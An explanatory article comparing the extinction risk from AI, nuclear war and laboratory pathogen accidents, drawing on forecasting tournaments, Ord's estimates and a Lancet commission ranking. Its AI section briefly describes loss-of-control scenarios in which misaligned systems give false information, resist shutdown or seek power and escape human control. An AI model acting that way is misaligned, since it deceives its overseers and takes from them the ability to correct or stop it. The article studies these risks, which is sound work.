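# Is AI a greater existential threat than nuclear war or laboratory accidents with pathogens?

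## What is being compared

People might cause human extinction through artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war or laboratory accidents with dangerous microbes. The comparison reached a wide public in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that hosts the statement, went further than the statement itself by placing AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline. The signatories gave no probability for any of the dangers, and they referred to pandemics in general, most of which have had nothing to do with laboratories.

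Whether AI is the most likely of the three to end humanity is a separate question, and an ambiguous one. People who agree on every fact about nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI can still rank the risks differently, depending on whether they count deaths or only outcomes with no survivors, or on whether they are considering this decade or this century.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

Extinction means the death of every human being. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to respond. Forecasters often use a proxy that is easier to judge. A 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast such risks treated a fall in the world's population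 below 5,000 as extinction, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an irreversible loss of most of humanity's future prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples in which many people survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. A permanent loss of control to AI systems would also be an existential catastrophe, even if people survived.

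The word "permanent" makes this wider notion hard to apply. As Greaves notes, someone who lived through the start of a worldwide dictatorship could not know whether it would last. If it fell after eighty years, it would have been a horror, but perhaps not an existential catastrophe. The notion also has no sharp threshold for severity. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplies some of the field's best-known estimates, deliberately left the threshold vague. In the passage quoted in *clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he requires only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone, with very little remaining.

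A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but authors differ on how large. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists one definition that starts at 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another that starts at 10% of the world's population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely set the threshold at 100 million deaths. COVID-19 caused around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to the World Health Organization figure cited in *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' duties to prevent biological disasters. That is above the 10 million threshold but far below the 10% one, since it was about 0.2% of the people then alive.

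Time limits also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Williams's tournament counted one only if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. *The extinction tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history qualifies, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

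The clearest example of a global catastrophe that falls short of extinction is a very large nuclear famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling by Xia and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia leads to more than 5 billion deaths, chiefly because smoke from burning cities dims the sun and crops fail. Other modellers expect much less smoke and a milder outcome. Even in the worse case, nearly 3 billion of some 8 billion people would still be alive, more than the world's population in 1945. Such a war would pass every threshold for a global catastrophe, but whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors managed to rebuild.

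### The three hazards

Nuclear war here means a war between nuclear-armed states in which they use nuclear weapons, whether a government starts it on purpose or because of a false alarm. Such wars could differ greatly in size, and the same modelling gives more than 2 billion deaths for one between India and Pakistan.

A laboratory accident is an unintended infection or release during legitimate research. This comparison concerns accidents with potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease if they get out. Outbreaks are categorized by how they start, so the same strain of influenza could pass from a farm animal to a farmer (a natural outbreak), infect a technician through a torn glove (an accident), or be taken from the lab by someone who intends to spread it (an attack).

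These origins call for different evidence. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give microbes new or stronger abilities, describes an argument by the researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby that the record of past laboratory accidents at least allows a quantitative estimate of accident risk. Estimates made that way have still differed enormously. No comparable record exists for attacks, which depend on what a few malevolent people decide to do. Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of event has happened. The 2022 tournament handled such cases by counting fractions. If a panel of experts later gave a 30% chance that an outbreak had come from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a laboratory escape.

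For the same reason, readers cannot take published figures for an "engineered pandemic" as figures for laboratory accidents. The phrase specifies how the pathogen was made but not how it got out. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of several large-scale risks, says that such a pandemic could begin with an accidental leak during research or with intentional release by a malicious person or group. It then quotes the best-known estimates, each of which combines both causes in one number. Accidents could account for most of that number or almost none of it. The label also excludes accidents with unmodified microbes, so an accident figure is not simply part of an engineered-pandemic figure.

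AI is the hardest hazard to define, because the same technology could do harm in two different ways. In misuse, AI does what people ask when they want to carry out a cyberattack or get help with a weapon. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe such a scenario in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In their scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they write, the systems need enough capability to undermine control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a position that gives them the opportunity, such as access to computing power or permission to run code and move money.

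The usual worry about that tendency is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This requires no malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which looked the same as learning to collect the coin during training. A much more capable misaligned system might give false information or resist shutdown so that it could keep pursuing the wrong aim.

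Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, and Bengio and colleagues count that case as loss of control because nobody can stop the system afterwards. They treat separately what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control erodes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares their definition with the one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A system that ignored its operators for an afternoon could meet the European definition but not the stricter one from Bengio and colleagues.

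### From the event to extinction

For any of these hazards, the chance of extinction is the product of two numbers:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction given the event)

The first factor is the chance that the triggering event happens, whether that is a nuclear war, a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, or humans losing control of AI. The second is the chance that everyone dies if that event happens.

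An invented example shows why the two factors should be considered separately. Suppose hazard A has a 20% chance of happening this century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone if it does. Its extinction risk is 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02%. Hazard B has only a 1% chance of happening, but a 1 in 5 chance of then killing everyone, so its extinction risk is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Hazard A is twenty times more likely to happen, but hazard B is ten times more likely to cause extinction. Someone who argues that nuclear war is the greater threat because it is easier to imagine happening has considered only how likely the disaster is. Someone who argues that a superhuman machine would leave no survivors has considered only how deadly it would be.

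When the probability of an event is multiplied by the probability of extinction given that event, the event has to have the same definition in both. Widening the definition of loss of control to include an AI that disobeys for an afternoon makes the event much more probable and extinction given the event much less probable. If both probabilities use the wider definition, their product stays the same. Multiplying the high probability of the loosely defined event by the high lethality of the strictly defined one overstates the risk.

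Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a calculation of this form. They start from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would set off a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They double this range because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accident, then multiply it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% of such a pandemic from research worldwide. For the second factor, they assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives a yearly risk of 1.6 to 80 in 100 million.

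Undoing the doubling leaves 0.8 to 40 in 100 million for the part due to accidents. This still isn't purely the risk of extinction by accident, because the 1 in 10,000 also covers the permanent collapse of civilisation and allows for cases in which scientists intend the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary, and meant it to be very conservative. If the true value were 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the result would be a hundred times higher or lower, however carefully Gryphon Scientific had counted accidents. All three hazards have this problem, since nobody has ever observed the second factor for any of them.

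### Four choices that can reverse a ranking

Ranking the hazards requires first deciding which outcome to count, over what period, what each hazard includes, and whether to consider current or future technology. Each of these choices can reverse the ranking, even among people who agree on the facts.

In the example of hazards A and B, the ranking depends on the outcome being compared, with A first for disasters and B first for extinctions. Moving from extinction to existential catastrophe can change the ranking again, because the broader category adds wars and pandemics from which societies never recover, while for AI it adds futures in which people survive under AI systems, or under rulers equipped with them, that they can never remove.

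The period matters because some risks recur while others may pass. Suppose one hazard carries a 0.01% chance of extinction every year, and another carries a single 0.5% chance, all of it in the next twenty years, while a new technology comes into use. The first hazard is the smaller risk over twenty years, at about 0.2%, but the larger over a century, at about 1%. Published estimates often differ in both outcome and period. In Williams's table of estimates for biological risk, one source gives the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, another the chance of extinction by 2100, and a third the chance that more than 95% of the population will have died by 2100. Williams warns that these differences complicate any comparison.

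The three categories are not equally broad. Nuclear war includes wars that governments choose to start, and AI risk as a whole includes deliberate misuse, but laboratory accidents by definition exclude deliberate releases of pathogens. Laboratory accidents could therefore rank low even if biological risks as a whole rank high, and AI might rank high largely because of misuse, including misuse that causes a pandemic.

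The three threats also differ in how much of the technology already exists. There were about 12,500 nuclear warheads as of 2023, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. The worst pathogen is partly hypothetical. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no single disease that combined extreme transmissibility, lethality, resistance to countermeasures and global reach, but each trait exists somewhere (untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who falls ill with it, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every community on Earth), and biotechnology might one day combine them. The gap between present and future technology is wider still for AI. The 2023 press release referred to "advanced, future AI systems", and Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving. Most of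 the case for ranking AI first therefore depends on advances after 2025, while the danger of nuclear war requires no new technology.

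## How experts and forecasters have ranked the three

Most people who have put numbers on these dangers since 2008 rank AI first for extinction this century, but the order is not settled. In the most detailed study so far, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions) put AI ahead of nuclear war for extinction by 2100. They put nuclear war ahead for mass death by 2100, and for both extinction and mass death by 2030. Hardly anyone has ranked laboratory accidents separately, because the usual category, engineered pathogens, combines accidents with attacks.

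### The Oxford survey and Ord's estimates

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford how likely various disasters were by 2100. The median estimate for human extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear war. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, lists the survey's figure for extinction from disease, natural or engineered, as 2.05%. Participants also gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people, according to Hadshar's comparison of older and newer estimates of AI risk. The typical participant apparently thought that an AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors. People who chose to attend a conference on global catastrophes probably took such dangers more seriously than most.

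In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are his best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten. His nuclear figure is low partly because he knew of no scientific mechanism by which an all-out war with existing arsenals would cause human extinction, and no solid account of how it could end civilisation for good.

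In a talk in early 2024, Ord said the nuclear danger had grown since he finished the book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than he had foreseen, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had left the field. He saw both good and bad changes in pandemic risk. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before, but several vaccines had arrived within a year, faster than experts had thought possible.

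Ord's view of AI was also mixed. Companies were racing harder, but governments had started to pay attention. The leading systems had also changed from game-playing agents to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from their training text and don't have to be agents. Ord expected people to build agents out of them anyway, as companies since have. He offered no new probabilities because he thought none of the old ones had changed much. By his estimates, the nuclear risk would have to rise a hundredfold to match the risk from AI.

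### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to improve forecasts by having people argue about them. From June to October 2022, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, where they read one another's forecasts, tried to change one another's minds, and drafted a joint summary of the best arguments for higher and lower numbers. After that, they made their final forecasts.

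Because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, the organisers paid for persuasive arguments and accurate short-term forecasts. For forecasts about years after 2030, they also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants score well if they correctly guess what the other superforecasters and experts will predict.

Participants answered the questions about pathogens in a separate survey, without debate, because the Institute's funders worried that written arguments about how an engineered disease could kill everyone might help someone who wanted to make one. They took this survey once before the tournament and once after it. The other figures below come from Hadshar and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). All are medians for the period up to 2100.

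| Hazard | Superforecasters: over 10% of humanity dies | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts in the field: over 10% of humanity dies | Experts in the field: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. AI experts gave higher probabilities for AI than nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons at both thresholds. The experts' estimates put nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens for killing a tenth of humanity but below them for extinction, where the biologists' median was 1% and the nuclear specialists' was 0.55%. Williams writes that every group in the tournament considered biological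 risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, but those two medians do not fit her statement.

Comparing figures in the expert columns requires care because each comes from a different group. About 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and 7 biological experts judged their own subjects, and nobody checked whether "3%" meant the same thing to each group. The superforecasters' estimates are a better basis for a ranking, since largely the same people judged all three risks.

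Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was to end in extinction. For the superforecasters, the result is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens. For the experts, it is 25%, 7% and 33%. Dividing one median by another is crude, and nobody in the tournament gave these numbers directly. The superforecasters put AI first for extinction because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than the other two to end that way. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because AI might be able to hunt down survivors.

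The order also depends on the date. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.001% chance of causing extinction by 2030 and AI a 0.0001% chance. The two groups of experts gave the same 0.02% chance of extinction by 2030 for each, but a higher chance of catastrophe for nuclear weapons, at 1% against 0.35% for AI. Both the superforecasters and the experts thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2050. Nearly everyone who ranked AI first was therefore talking about systems they did not expect to exist within eight years.

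#### The missing figure for laboratory accidents

Only one of the tournament's published questions isolates laboratory accidents. Forecasters estimated how many escapes would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The median was 0.5 among biological experts and 0.68 among superforecasters, so both groups thought such an escape quite possible. But 1,000 deaths is very far from extinction, and the tournament has no forecast for extinction by laboratory accident.

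The two groups' answers on engineered pathogens are also hard to reconcile. The experts expected slightly fewer escapes than the superforecasters did, and fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths, yet they rated extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times more likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their forecasts of particular events with their forecast of the overall risk. She also wonders whether the experts were considering a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. If they were, part of their 1% estimate reflects risk from AI as much as from biology, and that part doesn't measure the risk from accidents.

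#### Why the groups did not converge

Karger and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite being offered money to do so. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

Much of the argument about nuclear war was over what to count. Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, so many participants started from a base rate of zero and then had to decide how far above it to go. Others started from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which they counted as either one hostile use or two in 77 years. One team reported that such choices changed its estimates by a factor of ten or more.

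Participants disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time and whether it would have a workable way to kill everybody. Sceptics pointed to the poor record of past AI forecasts and to the millions of people in remote places, whom an AI system would have little reason to pursue. Their opponents replied that an AI system could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

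A survey after the tournament helps to separate these two disagreements. Participants were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the gap remained under this assumption, so the larger disagreement seems to be over what happens after AGI arrives.

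The Institute also found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term indicators, though they expected very different things by 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

An account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, helps explain the deadlock. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He also thought the organisers should have spent most of the time on a few central disagreements instead of spreading the debate over 59 questions. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he found no way to get them to look at it closely. McCluskey had a side in the argument, but later events could test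 his complaint about hype.

### How the forecasts on AI have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that all groups of participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In the clearest case, AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%.

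Language models also scored higher than most participants had expected on three standard tests (competition mathematics, knowledge across many subjects and long-passage reading). On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the actual results of the three tests and the Olympiad, and the experts had given 24.6%.

This counts against the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but less than it might seem. Across all the resolved questions, which included hydrogen prices and nuclear stockpiles as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and the level of long-term risk they predicted, from AI or anything else. So far, these accuracy results don't give a reason to trust one group over the other.

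The errors also concern the speed of progress, which is the smaller of the two disagreements. If fast progress convinced the superforecasters that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own conditional answers suggest they would put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. That would widen AI's lead over nuclear war but still leave their estimate far below the experts'.

A revision could matter more for catastrophes short of extinction, because nuclear war leads AI by less than twofold. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimates of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. Astral Codex Ten calculated that a proportional increase would raise the superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%. That would put AI above their 4% for nuclear war, and their rankings for catastrophe and extinction would then agree. But most of the people the Institute called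 back in 2023 declined to make such a revision.

Some good forecasters are more worried about AI than the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, so this figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's 2.13%, but the difference is too large to be easily explained by definitions alone.

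Superforecasters and experts agreed more on how to spend money than on how likely each disaster was. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra 10,000 dollars and of the time of 100 new researchers. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked how to divide 50 billion dollars in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which is compatible with believing nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe.

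### The Lancet Commission's pyramid

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a ranking of threats to health, without probabilities. It sorted hundreds of threats into four levels, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. The top level, for threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100, includes nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons. The commission placed 15 "major catastrophic threats" below that level, among them climate change, smoking and natural pandemics not involving AI.

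A threat is placed in the top level because of the worst it could do, so the level doesn't show whether nuclear conflict or AI is more likely to end humanity. In principle, a threat with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone could be in the same level as one with a one-in-ten chance. Some of the list seems to rest on a different measure. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) with a co-chair of the commission, describes in its introduction 16 factors plus hypertension, each of which the commission expected to take over a billion years of life in the next 75 years. That would explain why obesity and high blood pressure are in the same pyramid as nuclear war. The same introduction calls the malicious use of AI a "wildcard".

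The commission's category for AI is also narrower than Ord's, or at least different. It covers misuse, and loss of control appears in neither of the two upper levels. The commission supports the claim that AI could cause extinction, but through misuse, which Ord's 1 in 10 estimate mostly leaves out.

Laboratory accidents appear in neither of the upper levels, which have an AI-designed weapon at the top and a natural pandemic one level down. This omission is only weak evidence that accidents are less dangerous, because a list organised by disease, behaviour and type of conflict could easily leave them out without anyone having judged them safe.

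### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody gets that kind of practice with extinction. People who predict elections or inflation have hundreds of results to learn from, and the superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38% was a better estimate than the AI experts' 3%. Survival has a 99.62% chance on the first estimate and a 97% chance on the second, so by Bayes' rule, someone who finds the two equally credible today should then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that participants could see this too, so they had little reason to adjust their answers to look good later.

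Reciprocal scoring was meant to fill this gap, on the theory that people who understand others' views well may also understand the world. The participants who scored best on it gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length.

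#### Who answers, and how the question is put

The experts who took part were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. Eight of the 14 biological experts were graduate students. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

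That seems plausible, but selection can also work in the other direction. Superforecasters built their records largely on questions where little changes, and a habit of expecting continuity may make them less accurate about a new technology. Their results on AI progress are at least consistent with that.

Wording may matter even more. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10 million", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One explanation is that people asked for a percentage tend to choose a number between 1 and 99. An employee of the Institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect was smaller for the experts and superforecasters, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem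 replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would be enormous.

Individual forecasts also differed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's final median was 0.0001%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 7 of 163 participants gave AI a zero chance of causing extinction by 2100, and 10 of 161 said the same of nuclear weapons, although zero is hard to defend as a probability for either.

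These problems distort the size of the estimates more than their order. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and pathogens as well. Such general pessimism, or a question format that inflates every answer, would raise all three estimates but could leave their ranking unchanged. Selection bias could change the ranking, because a group recruited partly through its interest in AI risk might overrate AI in particular.

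AI's first place is much more secure than the order of the other two. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics about 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate the risk from nuclear war about seven times as high as the risk from engineered pathogens. Ord's estimates cover a broader outcome than theirs, but that can hardly explain a reversal this large.

#### The criticism of Ord's estimates

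Ord's critics accept that the dangers he describes deserve attention, but they think his numbers are far too high. They say this matters because he uses the numbers to argue that the present century is uniquely dangerous and to decide which risks should come first. They point out that people have long predicted the end of the world, with a poor record, and that AI researchers badly overestimated progress in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. The point about AI researchers is weaker than it used to be, because the tournament's results show that informed people have lately underestimated AI progress.

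The critics also object that a single figure such as 1 in 30 obscures how many conditions must be met. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, a sufficiently deadly pathogen must be biologically possible, someone must make and release it, and public health measures and medicine must both fail everywhere. If each condition is doubtful, the probability that all of them are met may be tiny.

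Breaking a risk into steps does not always produce a tiny number, however. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did it for AI systems that can plan and understand their own strategic position. As Hadshar sets out his reasoning, he gave 65% to such systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that do very serious damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Together they give

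0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

or about 14% for a disaster costing over a trillion dollars. His estimate for existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%. Hadshar's table also has a figure of 0.0005% by 2120, from an author named Fodor. That is a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's figure, even though it covers fifty more years. Listing the steps shows readers where two people part company, but the probability of each step is still somebody's judgement.

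The most extreme criticism concerns nuclear war. Vasco Grilo, using a model based partly on past conflicts, estimates a yearly extinction risk hundreds of thousands of times lower than the one he infers from Ord. A reader replied that nobody should trust a single model that much. If there is even a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the yearly risk, far more than the model's own estimate. Grilo responded that a model predicting such a high risk deserves less than 1% weight because the historical record of wars counts against it.

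## Could nuclear war kill everyone?

On the evidence so far, a nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, although a large one could kill most people. Eight decades of alarms, accidents and crises put a rough limit on the probability of a nuclear war, but not on its effects, which depend on how cities burn, how high the smoke rises and what people do when harvests fail.

### The chance of a war

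The Lancet Commission considers nuclear war a possible but unlikely cause of human extinction. It counts 22 nuclear accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

Small faults have set off serious alarms. On 5 October 1960 the early-warning system of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, indicated with 99.9% certainty that the United States was under nuclear attack. A radar in Greenland had detected its own echo from the Moon. On 9 November 1979 an operator mistakenly connected a tape of a simulated attack to NORAD's system. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes both cases and reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack from 1977 to 1984, or about one every two and a half days. Staff presumably dismissed nearly all of them within minutes, so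 the number of "close calls" depends heavily on how serious an alarm must be to count as one.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark guesses that a nuclear war would most likely start by accident or misunderstanding. He thinks one might already have happened if not for individuals such as the Soviet officers Vasilii Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov.

Twenty-one close calls in 63 years is one every three years. Estimating the yearly risk of war from this rate requires an assumption about how likely a close call is to end in war. If the chance is 1 in 100, the yearly risk is about 0.3%, and if it is 1 in 10, about 3%. All 21 ended without war, which had an 81% chance of happening on the first assumption and an 11% chance on the second. That outcome is therefore about seven times as likely under the lower figure, but it doesn't rule out the higher one. People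 who think the safeguards worked will start with an estimate near 1 in 100 or below, and people who think the world was lucky will start higher.

#### What a clean record allows

The absence of any nuclear war since 1945 gives a limit that doesn't depend on how anyone counts close calls. Suppose the chance of war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 81 years without a war is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 81 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

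(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/81 ≈ 3.7%

If the yearly risk had been above about 3.7%, the chance of at least one nuclear war by now would have been more than 95%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The yearly risk of 3.7% is an upper bound, not a best guess. A yearly risk of 0.01% fits 81 years without a nuclear war better. But those 81 years are only weak reassurance, because they can't rule out a constant risk of 3.7% a year, which would make a nuclear war about 98% likely over the next century.

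The assumption of a constant rate is false, since October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, was more dangerous than most months of the 1990s. The 3.7% therefore applies to the average risk over the whole period, and next year's risk could be well above or below that. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb and war between nuclear-armed states became possible, raises the bound slightly, to 3.9%.

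#### Estimates and forecasts

Most published estimates are well under the bound. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project on the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion, gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. They thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War and that a nuclear escalation was most likely to start with an accident or a false alarm.

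Forecasts made at moments of tension vary far more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several from the autumn of 2022, because a major war could delay AI. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within twelve months at 16%, and some weeks later Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put it at 5%. Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%, while Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year at 1.6%.

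Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. Evidently, forecasters with good records on ordinary questions can still disagree widely on this one.

In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. According to the survey's press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (PAX sapiens, 2024), tension between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause,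 and six policies, including a secure network for crisis communications, could halve the risk if governments carried out all of them in full.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, found estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. The table converts the main figures to yearly rates, assuming the risk is constant over each period.

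| Basis | Event | As stated | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war since 1945 | Nuclear war | Upper bound only | At most 3.7% |
| Highest estimates found by Willis and colleagues | Nuclear war | Over 80% this century | Over 1.6% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
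| Superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues | 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |

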